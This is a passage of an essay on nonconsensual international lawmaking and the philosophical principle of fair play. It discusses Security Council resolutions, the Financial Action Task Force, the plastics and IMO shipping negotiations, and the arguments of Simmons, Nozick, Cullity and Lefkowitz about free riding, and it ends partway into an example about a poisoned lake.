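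The Council had issued binding orders before, but always about a specific conflict or crisis. Resolution 1373 had no geographical limit and no end date, which led some lawyers to call the Council a global legislator. It also set up a committee to monitor what states did, which none of the treaties had done. In 2004, the Council legislated again with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to prevent terrorist groups and other non-state actors from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. It did so again in 2014, when it ordered states to criminalize travelling abroad to join terrorist groups.

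The UN Security Council provides the clearest case of nonconsensual lawmaking in Krisch's study, but its small membership and veto limit its value as a precedent. The Council has fifteen members, and each of the five permanent ones can veto a resolution. By Helfer's count, 176 states had no vote on Resolution 1373, while the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France could each have blocked it. The Council can't bind a permanent member that objects, and on many global problems a permanent member is the most important holdout.

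The resolutions also targeted groups that almost every government wanted to suppress. Permanent members could agree to act against al-Qaeda without giving up anything they valued. The Council also left the treaties in place. It urged states to ratify them and later described ratification as "an absolute priority".

Much of the detail came from the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 group of large industrialized democracies set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. The Task Force extended its work to terrorist financing in October 2001. Its recommendations, which cover matters such as how banks should identify their customers, are not legally binding. Most countries have never been full members.

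The Task Force nonetheless works with regional partner bodies to assess countries well beyond its membership, and publishes lists of those with serious failings. Banks then look more closely at payments to and from a listed country, which makes the payments slower and more expensive, and some banks stop doing business there. In the most serious cases, the Task Force calls on governments to take their own measures. A country can be legally free to ignore the recommendations, but its importers may still have trouble paying for goods. In 2005, the Security Council strongly urged all UN members to follow the recommendations, which gave the standards of a fairly small group some of the authority of the United Nations.

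### Bypassed, and by whom

Krisch concluded that states had not replaced consent with majority rule. International law "retains much of its consensual character", he wrote, but states increasingly bypass it, above all through unilateral and informal action. In his three cases, this often produced a hierarchy in which a few powerful states made decisions that the rest could hardly influence.

Critics of the consent requirement had hoped for something like a world legislature, in which every state would give up its veto but keep a vote. When the United States applies its antitrust law abroad, or a group of rich countries drafts financial standards, other states have neither. Krisch found that such arrangements sometimes offered outsiders formal procedures and a right to take part, but he thought this did little to make up for the loss.

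Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, another reply from 2014, questioned whether much had been lost. In their view, consent had never greatly hindered the most powerful states, which could move between treaties and organizations until they got what they wanted. They borrowed the lawyer Joseph Weiler's comparison of most states' consent to that of a computer user clicking "I Agree" on a software company's terms. Small states can't realistically stay out, just as the user can't realistically do without the software.

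Benvenisti and Downs even saw an advantage in making power more visible. A powerful state that acts through a treaty can point to everyone's signature, whereas one that acts openly without consent has to give reasons, and its critics can demand hearings, explanations and review. They therefore thought Krisch had not substantiated his claim that most states participated less effectively in the new arrangements than in traditional treaty-making.

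The challenge is fair, because Krisch would need to show how much influence small states had before. But the comparison with software fits some treaties better than others. Signing may be unavoidable when a treaty controls access to trade or finance, but a free rider on climate policy can refuse to sign and does better by staying out, so the right to refuse has real value there even to a small state.

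Benvenisti and Downs also warned against assuming that the trend would continue. They argued that much of it came from the George W. Bush administration's preference for informal coalitions over binding treaties. They expected a declining power to return to formal institutions to preserve its influence, and suggested that the United States might be doing so in talks on a trade agreement with Pacific countries. The United States signed that agreement in 2016 but withdrew in 2017, so the prediction failed in that case. Their more general warning has held up better. After losing their most powerful partner, the other eleven countries still concluded an ordinary treaty, suspending several rules on patents and medicines that the United States had wanted.

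Ginsburg accepted more of Krisch's account. The nineteenth-century legal historian Henry Maine had described a movement "from status to contract", as people's rights and duties came to depend more on what they had agreed to and less on their social position. Ginsburg suggested that international law was now moving part of the way back toward status. He thought the new power came more from knowing how to use a complicated system of rules and organizations than from force. The Task Force fits this description fairly well until it lists a country, when access to banks begins to matter more than expertise.

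### Majority votes and tacit amendment

The forms of lawmaking best able to bind a holdout legally are also the rarest. According to Meyer, few organizations other than the Security Council can make decisions that formally bind members who object. One is the International Monetary Fund. Helfer noted that some IMF amendments bind every member once three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, have approved them. Votes depend largely on economic size, and the United States has more than 15% of them, so it can block such an amendment by itself, while almost every other member can be outvoted.

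Environmental treaties loosen the consent requirement in two ways. Some let a majority adopt an amendment. Others use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect after a set period unless enough parties object. But Helfer found that states seldom give up both safeguards at once. When a majority can adopt an amendment, each state usually still has to ratify it. When ratification is unnecessary, the parties usually adopt the amendment by consensus or let a state that objects opt out.

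The best-known exception to the requirement of consent is the Montreal Protocol. Its parties can speed up the phase-out of a chemical they already control by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds even those that voted against it. The majority must include most of the industrialized countries voting and most of the developing ones, and the parties may vote only after trying to reach consensus. Up to the time of Helfer's article, they had adopted every such change by consensus.

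The power to vote may still have mattered, because a state that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to settle. If so, it did so among parties that largely agreed on what to do. Helfer pointed out that nobody had tested these procedures on a question that fundamentally divided the parties. Two sets of negotiations have since come close to such a test.

### Plastics

In 2022, UN members agreed to negotiate a treaty on plastic pollution. The draft rules of procedure allowed two-thirds of the participants to decide matters of substance if every effort at consensus failed. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and others objected to this rule at a five-day session in Paris in 2023, and the dispute took up much of the first two days. The negotiators ended the dispute by recording that they disagreed about the rule. More than a hundred countries later supported limits on plastic production, but major oil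 producers opposed them. A session in Geneva in August 2025 ended without a treaty.

Even a vote in favour would not have bound the oil producers to the treaty, since each state would still have had to ratify it. But a treaty among a hundred other countries could reduce demand for what they sell, so they had good reason to keep their veto over its text. The supporters could in principle leave and write their own treaty, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s after consensus-based talks disappointed them. Meyer argues that states hesitate to do this because they would have to build new institutions and reopen settled questions. In these talks, consent persisted in its strongest form, giving each state a say over what others may agree as well as over its own obligations.

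### Shipping

The shipping negotiations are a harder test because the states involved already have a voting rule. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, oversees MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships. Two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt an amendment to the part that covers air pollution. The amendment then takes effect unless, within a set period, either a third of the parties or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage object. A party can still opt out, but its ships may have to follow the new rule at the ports of parties that accepted it.

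In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The framework would have required ships to reduce the emissions from their fuel gradually, and to buy "remedial units" if they missed their targets. The proceeds would have helped developing countries clean up their shipping. Formal adoption was due in October 2025. Before that meeting, the United States threatened governments that supported the framework with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. Members then voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year.

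The adjournment needed only a simple majority. If all 57 had then voted against adoption, the framework would have had 49 of 106 votes, well short of two-thirds. Some of the 57 may only have wanted more time. It is hard to tell how many were responding to American pressure and how many had their own doubts about the cost.

The framework seemed to recover during 2026. In September, Schuler reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) that it had come through another round largely intact, although the United States and several oil producers had tried to weaken it. But the next working group produced no agreed text, and several delegations argued that compulsory payments did not belong in that part of MARPOL (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026). If they were right, members could not rely on tacit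 acceptance for the payments and might need a new treaty.

The IMO had set aside December 4, 2026 for a vote on adoption, but never held it. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reported Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez's explanation that members were looking for a compromise and that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work of writing guidelines and arranging verification. This resembles Helfer's worry that binding unwilling states would lead to disobedience. Shipping depends on governments to inspect vessels and certify fuels, so a rule that many of them resent could fail in practice even if it were legally sound.

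Members instead approved the outline of a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two tiers of targets with a single path that divides at an unspecified later date, and it leaves the targets undecided. Companies that missed them could invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return on the money. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned.

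Most governments had wanted something stronger. Carbon Brief listed the European Union, China, Brazil and small island states among the framework's supporters, and World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blamed the delay on differences with "a handful of countries". The supporters may have lacked the required two-thirds of the votes, or they may have had enough and chosen not to use them. Either way, members were not prepared to impose a costly rule on powerful states that opposed it, even though the treaty does not require every state's consent.

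Smaller states had much less success in holding out for what they wanted. Pacific islands had first asked for a flat charge on all shipping emissions, then accepted the framework as a compromise. Tonga expressed "fundamental concern" about parts of the new text, but the meeting approved it as the basis for further talks. The two cases are not quite alike, because Tonga was objecting to a draft rather than a final rule, but the difference in outcome is what one would expect from Krisch's account.

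States have also acted outside the IMO. The European Union already charges for emissions from ships that call at its ports, and according to Gao, regional regulation has continued despite the delay at the IMO. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants the IMO's rules to replace such charges once they are in force, so that nobody pays twice for the same emissions. Tuvalu has no large market to regulate, but its foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said that island nations were willing to take the fight elsewhere, perhaps to the International Court of Justice.

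## The principle of fair play and its critics

The principle of fair play applies only to those who benefit from other people's sacrifices and requires them to make a fair sacrifice in return. A powerful state or a majority vote can sometimes make a holdout comply, but that does not show that the holdout owed anyone its cooperation. The welfare argument does not show this either, because it applies equally to free riders and to bystanders who have taken nothing. Philosophers developed the principle of fair play to explain the duties of individuals, especially citizens' duty to obey the law, and have tested it mainly on imaginary neighbours, passengers and fishermen.

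### The conditions of fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out the principle in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955). He argued that people who restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise "have a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". This right does not depend on any promise by the beneficiaries. According to Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of course notes, Hart based it on equality. Those who followed the rules gave up some freedom, and requiring the beneficiaries to follow them too makes everyone's freedom equal again.

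John Rawls developed the idea in a 1964 essay and called it the duty of fair play. It applies to a just and mutually beneficial scheme that needs nearly everyone's cooperation, but whose gains a person can share without cooperating. Hart's principle covered anyone who had benefited, while Rawls limited his to those who had accepted the benefits. Much of the later debate has been about whether that restriction is right.

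Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, thought that two of Rawls's other conditions were unnecessary. The first was that the benefits must depend on everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperating. Suppose a town maintains its water pressure by forbidding residents to water their lawns in the evening, although the pressure would hold even if half of them did. A resident who waters her lawn anyway harms nobody, but she takes advantage of the neighbours who obey. The second was that the scheme must be just. A member who receives less than a fair share of the benefits may be excused from complying, but it is hard to see why this should excuse another member who receives a full share.

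With these changes, a person owes a share of the burdens of a scheme if:

1. Other people are actually cooperating in the scheme and producing a benefit.
2. They bear real burdens to produce it, such as work, expense or limits on their freedom.
3. She gains on balance, meaning that she is better off with the benefit and her share of the burdens than she would be with neither.
4. The scheme divides the burdens fairly and asks no more of her than a fair share.
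5. She has accepted the benefit, and has not merely received it. (Philosophers dispute this condition.)

*The Free Rider Problem*, Garrett Cullity's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a village that needs a fence against tigers. Suppose the fence takes 90 days' work, and safety is worth 30 days' work to each of ten villagers. If all ten build it, each works 9 days, for a net gain of 21. If one stays at home, the other nine each work 10 days, for a net gain of 20, while she gains 30. The case meets the first four conditions, so unless acceptance is also necessary, she owes the others 9 days' work, which would make up for the extra day each of them worked.

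The third condition does not require her to gain from her own work. Staying at home is tempting because the others will build the fence anyway, so her 9 days would make her no safer. Koltonski (2016), in *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefits Proviso Mistake*, rejected this condition, arguing that a person can owe a share of the burdens even if she does not gain from the scheme. Most philosophers have kept it, and Simmons thought the principle would be obviously objectionable if schemes did not have to benefit their members.

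The first condition means that fair play can't oblige anyone to start a scheme. If nobody builds a fence, nobody is free riding. Cullity considered whether people could cause a catastrophe in this way without any of them doing wrong. He doubted that this often happens, because people who use up a shared resource usually wrong those who come later and find too little left.

The principle also does not fully determine what a fair share is. Simmons suggested that each person's burden should be proportionate to her benefit. But a frail villager may find 9 days of building much harder than a strong one does, and Armstrong noted in *Fairness, Free-Riding and Rainforest Protection* (2016) that ability to pay might also affect what each person owes.

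### How fair play differs from consent, gratitude and welfare

Simmons used another example to show that fair play is not a disguised form of consent. The tap water in a neighbourhood has turned yellow and tastes bad, so a majority of residents vote to dig a well. Jones votes against it and angrily refuses to take part. Once his neighbours have dug the well, he goes there every night and takes water that nobody will miss. He never agreed to pay, yet he seems to owe a share of the cost because he takes the water. By contrast, someone who had promised to help dig the well would owe that help even if she never drank from it.

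Fair play also differs from gratitude. A gift may call for thanks, but the giver can't demand anything in return, and the recipient can usually choose how to show her thanks. The nine villagers built their fence for their own safety, not out of kindness to the tenth, so she may owe them little gratitude. They can still complain that she did none of the work.

The fair-play argument differs most clearly from the welfare argument when free riding does no harm. In *Moral Free Riding*, Cullity (1995) described a passenger who rides without paying on an efficient bus service that trusts people to buy tickets. The bus would have run anyway, and one missing fare makes no noticeable difference to anyone. Her conduct has a small chance of doing harm, but so do most innocent actions. If she acts wrongly, it must be for some reason other than harm.

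### Nozick's public-address system

Robert Nozick rejected the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his best-known example, some of your neighbours find a public-address system and start a daily programme of entertainment. They assign each of the neighbourhood's 365 adults, including you, one day to play records, read the news and tell amusing stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed what you heard. When your turn comes after 138 days, Nozick argued, you are "surely not" obliged to give up the day.

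The neighbours are running a real scheme and have given up their time for it, so the first two conditions hold. But Nozick added that you might rather keep your day and have no broadcasts than give up the day and have all of them. In that case you do not gain on balance, so the third condition fails and you are not bound. The example is a good objection to Hart's wording, which required only that a person had benefited, but not to a principle that includes the third condition. Nozick himself suggested adding such a condition.

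He then supposed that the broadcasts were just worth a day of your time, while your neighbours treasured them, and asked why you should do as much as they do. This objection concerns the fourth condition, that the division be fair. Simmons replied that your fair share might be an hour of broadcasting, while an enthusiast's might be a day and a half. He was not sure whether people would still object to the demand.

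Suppose the broadcasts are worth three days of your time and your neighbours ask for only an hour. The first four conditions now hold, but you never asked for the broadcasts. Nozick thought people can't put you in their debt merely by giving you something valuable and then demanding payment. Otherwise, they could throw books into your house and charge you for them. His remaining objection is that the first four conditions aren't sufficient without the fifth. A defender of fair play can either require acceptance or explain why some unrequested benefits create debts when the books do not.

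### Receiving and accepting

Simmons argued that fair play binds only people who have accepted the benefits. He imagined a mad doctor who kidnaps him and injects a drug that makes him stronger and more intelligent. He would benefit, but it would be absurd to say that he had accepted the injection. To accept a benefit, he argued, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. Jones accepted the water by going to the well.

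This test is easy to apply to what Simmons called "readily available" benefits, which people can avoid without inconvenience. If Nozick's neighbours had put on their entertainment in a rented building, anyone who went in would have accepted it. "Open" benefits are harder to avoid, like the broadcasts, which you could escape only by staying indoors with the windows closed. Police protection can be either kind. A householder who asks officers to watch her house while she is away has accepted their help, but she benefits from their ordinary patrols unless she leaves the area.

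Acceptance is hardest to establish for non-excludable goods. The builders of the fence cannot exclude the tenth villager from its protection, and she cannot decline that protection without moving away. She sleeps behind the fence whether she welcomes it, resents it or is indifferent to it, so her behaviour does not show whether she has accepted the benefit.

For open benefits, Simmons had to judge acceptance by people's attitudes and beliefs. A person accepts such a benefit only if she doesn't regard it as forced on her, thinks it is worth what it requires of her, and understands that it comes from other people's cooperation. Simmons doubted that many citizens think of government in this way. Some hardly notice what it provides, some think it costs too much, and others see it as a service they buy with their taxes. He concluded that fair play could explain the political obligations of very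 few citizens, and probably of none. Rawls had also stopped using the principle to explain why most citizens should obey the law.

Simmons admitted that people often call someone a free rider even if she has not accepted a benefit. He gave the example of Willie, who lives in an apartment and enjoys his tidy neighbourhood, but would rather live in an ugly one than spend his free time on upkeep. To show that Willie owes nothing, Simmons compared him with Sam, a salesman who works in the neighbourhood and enjoys its beauty just as much. Simmons thought everyone would laugh at the residents if they demanded that Sam help with the gardening.

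But Willie is a poor test of whether acceptance matters, because by his own reckoning the tidy neighbourhood is not worth the work, so he may already be exempt under the third condition. A better test is someone who gains on balance but does not believe it. Suppose the tenth villager sincerely thinks there are no tigers. The fence protects her as much as anyone, but on Simmons's account she owes nothing, because she does not think its protection is worth 9 days' work. Lefkowitz (2011), in *The Principle of Fairness and States' Duty to Obey International Law*, agreed that a person who sincerely misjudges the benefit has no duty of fair play, however foolish the mistake.

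Now suppose she knows about the tigers and would gladly work for 9 days if that were the only way to be safe, but she stays at home because the others will build the fence without her. She takes its protection willingly and knowingly, so she does owe a share. Requiring acceptance therefore excuses people who are mistaken but not those who are cynical. This distinction seems reasonable, but the others may be unable to apply it, because a cynical villager can say that she does not believe in tigers.

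### Goods that everyone needs

In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, Klosko defended a version of the principle that does not require acceptance. He argued that merely receiving a public good can create a duty if three conditions hold. The good must be worth the effort recipients put into providing it, the scheme must distribute its benefits and burdens fairly, and the good must be "presumptively beneficial", meaning that we can assume it is indispensable to a satisfactory life.

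Klosko's main example of such a good is physical security. The villagers need not ask whether the tenth villager wanted a fence, because they can assume that anyone benefits from protection against tigers. They could not assume this about public broadcasts, which people can easily live without, so Klosko could agree with Nozick that you need not take your turn at the microphone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, Simmons was not persuaded by Klosko's position and called it a "disguised Natural Duty theory". A natural duty is one that people have regardless of what they have agreed to or accepted, such as a duty to help those in serious danger. If the tenth villager must help because safety is so important, perhaps that importance explains her duty and the others' sacrifices are irrelevant.

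We can test this by adding an eleventh villager, whose house stands on a rock that tigers can't climb. If she and the tenth owe the same amount of work, their duty probably comes from the other villagers' need. But most people would probably expect more from the tenth, who relies on the fence every night. This suggests that fairness explains at least part of what the tenth owes.

It is also unclear who should decide which goods are indispensable. Even philosophers who think some public goods are essential disagree about which ones. Patten's *Public Good Fairness*, for example, gives a more restrictive account than the political philosopher David Miller does. If a majority decides, it can impose its own tastes by calling them needs. But if each person decides for herself, the tenth villager can escape her obligation by denying that she needs protection, which is much the same problem that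 acceptance caused.

Agreement that everyone needs security would not settle how much they need. A second fence outside the first might make the village slightly safer but would hardly be indispensable. Not everyone would agree about the burdens either. Cullity mentioned self-reliant people in the backwoods of Idaho who might be better off without any government, partly because they would count the loss of their independence as a burden. Klosko's argument is therefore most convincing for basic protection against a danger that nobody can reasonably deny, and less convincing for each further improvement.

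A person might also be able to get the good in another way. Suppose the tenth villager could make her own house equally safe with 5 days' work. The fence would save her only 5 days' work and she would owe 9 for it, so she would not gain by joining. If securing her own house would take 20 days, the fence would save her more than her share, and she could not use this excuse. Whether someone gains from a scheme therefore depends on what she could have done without it, as well as how much she needs the good.

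Alternatively, she may have wanted the villagers to cooperate differently. Suppose she proposed a night watch that would have kept everyone equally safe for only 4 days' work each, but the others preferred a fence. The fence still leaves her 21 ahead, so she appears to owe 9 days to a scheme she rightly thought inferior. The philosopher Calvin Normore has called fair play "a powerfully conservative principle" for this kind of reason, since it favours whichever scheme people happened to set up. The encyclopedia's reply is that someone who owes a share can still try to change the scheme. That is true, but it doesn't help her much if the others had no good reason to reject the plan that took less work. It would be better to ask, as part of the fourth condition, whether they chose the scheme fairly.

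Finally, she might accept that she owes something but offer to repay it differently, for example by cooking for the builders. If her cooking is worth as much to them as 9 days of work on the fence, fairness probably doesn't require her to build. But nothing can substitute for following some rules, such as closing the gate every night to keep the tigers out.

### What makes free riding wrong

In 1982 the philosopher Richard Arneson gave a different reason for not requiring recipients to accept the benefit. Someone who throws books into houses could have offered them for sale instead, but the villagers could not protect themselves without also protecting the tenth. Arneson argued that the lack of acceptance is no excuse when acceptance is impossible. He required that the good be worth its cost to each recipient, that the scheme divide its burdens fairly, and that it be impractical to attract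 contributors by offering them private benefits.

Cullity also thought that people can owe something for benefits they did not accept, and he wanted to explain why refusing to pay is unfair. He began with a passenger who does not buy a ticket. Her ride depends on other passengers' willingness to pay, yet she exempts herself from that requirement. Cullity described this as giving herself "objectionably preferential treatment".

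He compared her with a fisherman on a polluted lake. Everyone else agrees to stop polluting it and help clean it up. The fisherman refuses, saying that he did not ask for their help and that they can find another lake if they do not want to benefit him. In the example, his own pollution is too slight to affect the fish; if it killed them, the others could also complain of harm. Unlike the passenger, he has not sought the benefit, but he too depends on others' willingness to contribute while refusing to do so himself.

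Cullity mainly argues that nobody can explain why the passenger's choice to take the benefit should make a difference. Her intention to take it can't be what makes her conduct unfair, because passengers who pay have the same intention. Her conduct can also be unfair without an intention to take the benefit without paying, since she may have boarded expecting to pay a conductor and decided to keep her money only when none appeared. It would be irrational for her to say that she would be happy for nobody to pay, since she would lose the bus service. It would be just as irrational for the fisherman to say this, since his livelihood depends on the lake.

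This is a good argument against the view that taking a benefit is what makes free riding exploitative. But acceptance may still matter because it gives people some control over what they owe. The passenger could have walked, while the fisherman would have to give up his living to avoid the benefit. Nozick's example of the books is disturbing because it suggests that strangers could put you in debt whenever they liked.

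Cullity tried to prevent this by adding that a refusal to pay is fair if requiring payment in all similar cases would make almost everyone worse off. He imagined elves who repair the shoes he has left outside his door and then send him a reasonable bill. If he had to pay, in fairness everyone would have to pay for any unrequested benefit that was worth its price, and trade would become so inefficient that almost everyone would be worse off. The fisherman can't use this defence, because nearly everyone would benefit if people shared the costs of protecting the resources they depend on.

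He also allowed for local customs. If everyone in a town understands that leaving shoes outside is a request for repairs, a newcomer who leaves his shoes outside must pay for the repairs even if he did not know the custom. Other drawbacks of the scheme can excuse a refusal. If cleaning the lake makes the water unsafe for the fisherman's family to drink, he can count that against what the others ask of him. He may also refuse as a legitimate moral protest against the scheme.

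Cullity's additional condition answers much of Nozick's worry about unlimited debts, because people would owe only under arrangements that are generally useful. But it gives the fisherman less control than a right to refuse would. Someone who thinks people should always be able to choose their debts will still reject Cullity's conclusion, but must then let the fisherman profit from a cleanup he could easily afford to support.

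### Blame, payment, exclusion and force

If the tenth villager acts unfairly, the others can at least blame her, and they might be slower to trust her with the next project. Cullity's principle supports little more than this, because he wanted to show when a refusal is unfair, not what rights it gives other people. Hart and Arneson also thought that those who had done their share had a right to the same from the others, so the villagers could demand the missing work or something of equal value.

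A bus company can exclude a passenger by putting him off the bus, but the villagers can't exclude someone from the protection of their fence unless they drive her from her home. They could leave her out of other things they are free to share or withhold, such as a harvest feast. They could not cut off her access to a well she had helped to dig, because her share in the well does not depend on what she owes for the fence.

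Force requires more justification. Cullity thought that the other fishermen should not compel the one who refuses to pay. If they were entitled to enforce their own complaints, everyone else would be too, and nearly everyone would be worse off than if they left enforcement to the police. The fishermen also benefit from other people's willingness to leave it to the police, so they would be taking unfair advantage if they used force themselves. Cullity thought a scheme could fairly include coercion in its rules, but only if people still gained from the scheme on balance and it met his other conditions.

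In his encyclopedia entry, he added that coercion may be reasonable if a good is important enough and people are unlikely to produce it otherwise. But someone who wants to be left alone can object that this assumes what the group needs to prove, because the others are using their own standards of reasonable cooperation to justify forcing her to cooperate. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, also seems to rule out force against harmless free riders. Yet most people think it right to punish tax evasion, even though one person's unpaid tax may make no noticeable difference. Either the harm principle is wrong, or it must take account of the harm that would follow if evasion went unpunished and spread.

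How much the villagers would gain by using force depends on how badly they need the tenth villager's help. If they can build the fence without her, forcing her to work saves each of them only one day. If they can't, everyone's safety is at stake, but they can't yet accuse her of unfairness because there is no fence for her to free ride on. They would have to justify force by the danger to themselves. Fair play gives them a better reason to use force once the fence is standing and needs regular repairs, if one refusal is likely to lead to others and eventually to the fence falling down.

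## Whether states can owe each other fair play

Fair play might suit states better than the citizens for whom philosophers devised it. Although it may seem odd to say that a state, which has no mind of its own, has accepted a benefit, governments employ people to work out what other countries' conduct is worth to them. Few citizens do the same for their own country's laws.

### Accepting the benefits of international law

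David Lefkowitz argued in *The Principle of Fairness and States’ Duty to Obey International Law* that many states have a moral duty to obey international law simply because it is law. Some acts, such as genocide, would be wrong even if no law prohibited them. This duty would also cover rules with little moral force of their own, such as one that gives a coastal state control of fishing within 200 miles of its shores instead of 150.

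States that keep to such rules give up opportunities, and other states gain as a result. A government that doesn't prosecute foreign diplomats, for example, must tolerate some crimes at home, but its own diplomats can work safely abroad. If it knows that this safety depends on other states' restraint, and thinks the benefits it gets from the legal order as a whole outweigh the burdens, it has accepted those benefits, and on Lefkowitz's account it owes the other states its own obedience.

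Lefkowitz took this test of acceptance from Simmons, who had used it to show that few citizens, if any, owe obedience to their governments. Simmons also doubted that a modern state's legal system is a cooperative scheme at all, since most people just follow rules that others make and enforce. Lefkowitz thought neither objection worked between states. They have no government above them, so they largely make, apply and enforce the law among themselves. He suggested that this "horizontal" arrangement, which lawyers often regret, might have moral advantages. States also have more choice than citizens do, because they can refuse a treaty or object to a custom while it is forming.

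Some readers told Lefkowitz that coercion is as common between states as cooperation. He replied that coercion can support cooperation when it enforces the law, because it assures those who obey that others won't take advantage of them. That is true, but only some of the pressure that strong states put on weak ones enforces the law. The American threats before the 2025 shipping vote, for instance, did not enforce any rule. Lefkowitz also admitted that a state may have no real choice, because some countries have too few diplomats to keep track of new rules, let alone object to them.

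To say what a state believes, we have to refer to the people who act for it. Their motives are often unclear, but Lefkowitz pointed out that international lawyers already face this difficulty, because a practice becomes customary law only if states accept it as law. The problem is therefore familiar, but it may still be unsolved.

It is also unclear why a state's acceptance should matter morally. Respect for individuals is a good reason to let them decide which schemes to join, but a state does not deserve the same respect merely because the law treats it as a person. Lefkowitz instead appealed to a political community's claim to run its own affairs, which he derived from the autonomy of its members. This limits the argument to states whose governments can properly act for their people. He noted that a people might have other reasons to repay an illegitimate government's loan, which implies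 that the loan alone would not oblige them. By the same reasoning, a dictatorship could benefit from other states' restraint without its people owing anything in fairness, while a neighbouring democracy would owe its full share. That is reasonable towards people who had no say, but it exempts some of the holdouts that other states would most like to bind.

Fair play also cannot require a state to obey a clearly unjust rule, just as it cannot require a member of the Mafia to commit murder as his share of the work. Lefkowitz held that fair play cannot oblige even a legitimate state to comply with a clearly unjust treaty, though the state may have taken every step needed to make the treaty legally binding.

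The argument does less to bind holdouts than its conclusion suggests. Because a treaty binds only its parties, a state can obey all the law that applies to it and still free ride on a climate treaty it never joined. To decide whether fair play binds that state, one has to treat the treaty itself as a cooperative scheme and ask whether the state has accepted its benefits.

Lefkowitz briefly considered treaties whose benefits members can keep from outsiders. An outsider that tries to get those benefits might owe compliance with the treaty's terms, even if it does not think the benefits are worth the burden of complying. It would then have a moral obligation to comply but no legal one. Suppose the members of a treaty share storm forecasts only with each other, and a non-member gets them through a friendly official. That state is in much the same position as Jones, who refused to help dig the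 well and took the water at night.

### The excuse of a sincere mistake

Unlike some other benefits, a global public good reaches states without their having to try to get it. For benefits of this kind, Lefkowitz required the state to believe that what it receives is worth its share of the burdens. The belief need not be true, and it can rest on a comparison with any situation in which the scheme does not exist.

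Lefkowitz excuses sincere but foolish mistakes, even when someone grossly underestimates a benefit and makes little or no effort to check her judgment. He reasons that autonomous people are free to act on many bad judgments, including some that could ruin a scheme from which everyone gains. In his view, such a person is not exploiting the others because she is "perfectly willing to have the scheme collapse".

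One way to test whether a government really thinks an agreement is worthless is to see how it reacts when a member threatens to leave. If it protests, or quietly offers money to keep the member in, it probably values the agreement more than it admits. States also leave more evidence of their beliefs than individuals do. For example, one ministry may dismiss the danger of rising seas while another pays for higher sea walls.

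Even so, the concession removes much of the case against holdouts. It excuses every government that honestly misjudges the good, and it gives other governments a reason to pretend that they see no value in it. Lefkowitz recognized that people may suspect someone of lying if her denial is deeply unreasonable, and that the burden of proof then matters, especially if they want to coerce her. A careful free rider will usually escape if the participating states must prove that it is insincere, but if holdouts must prove their sincerity, some honest sceptics will have to contribute to something they consider useless.

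The duty would also depend on who was in government. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice, as presidents with different views on climate policy took office. If a state believes whatever its current government believes, a single election could end its duty of fair play, even though the other parties were still making the same sacrifices.

Lefkowitz made one exception, for cases where failing to contribute necessarily violates other people's basic rights. In those cases, even a sincere mistake does not remove the duty to contribute. But he thought this duty comes from the rights themselves, so a state would have it even if it neither needed nor received any benefit from the scheme. The duty therefore does not support the fair-play argument.

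Lefkowitz later put less weight on fair play. *The Legitimacy of International Law* (2020), a chapter in his book on the philosophy of international law, compares fair play with three other possible grounds for the law's authority: consent, democratic lawmaking, and the law's ability to help states do what they have most reason to do. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Comment on Lefkowitz, Philosophy and International Law*, he found that fair-play accounts must rely on consent, and perhaps become consent theories, to stop some people from imposing schemes on others.

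By 2023, he had settled on a different test, summarized in *Publications in Philosophy of International Law*. States have a moral duty to obey international law if and only if they will do more for justice by following it than by acting on their own judgment. Under this test, a sincere mistake is a much weaker excuse, because a government can be wrong about what justice requires. But the test no longer depends on whether the state has benefited from anyone's sacrifice, so it does not capture the specific complaint against free riders.

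### Ecuador's appeal

Armstrong kept the principle of fair play but dropped the requirement that benefits be accepted. His main example was a dispute over who should pay to protect the rainforest in Yasuní National Park, in eastern Ecuador. The park sits above almost 900 million barrels of oil, about a fifth of the country's reserves. Its forest stores carbon, contains an exceptional variety of species and is home to several Indigenous groups that have no contact with the outside world.

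In 2010, Ecuador offered to leave the oil in the ground if governments, charities and individuals paid 3.6 billion dollars by 2023 into a fund that the United Nations Development Programme would manage. When Ecuador gave up in August 2013, the fund had received about 13 million dollars, less than half a percent of the target. According to Armstrong, many people had worried about what would happen to their money if the appeal fell short. Some who gave nothing may therefore have been willing to pay if others did, so the shortfall does not show how many were free riding.

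Ecuador claimed a sovereign right to its oil and asked outsiders to pay for the benefit it would provide by not using that right. If it had no right to the oil, it would not be giving up anything of its own. Ecuador did not ask for charity or argue that natural resources belong to everyone, and Armstrong thought this could make its argument persuasive even to people who reject more ambitious theories of global justice.

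### Poisoned Lake

Armstrong argued that a duty to share costs can cross a border, using the example of a lake that supports fishing industries in two countries. A geyser on country A's side begins to release methane, which will soon kill all the fish. Country A can stop the methane with an expensive concrete cap, and asks country B to pay part of the cost.

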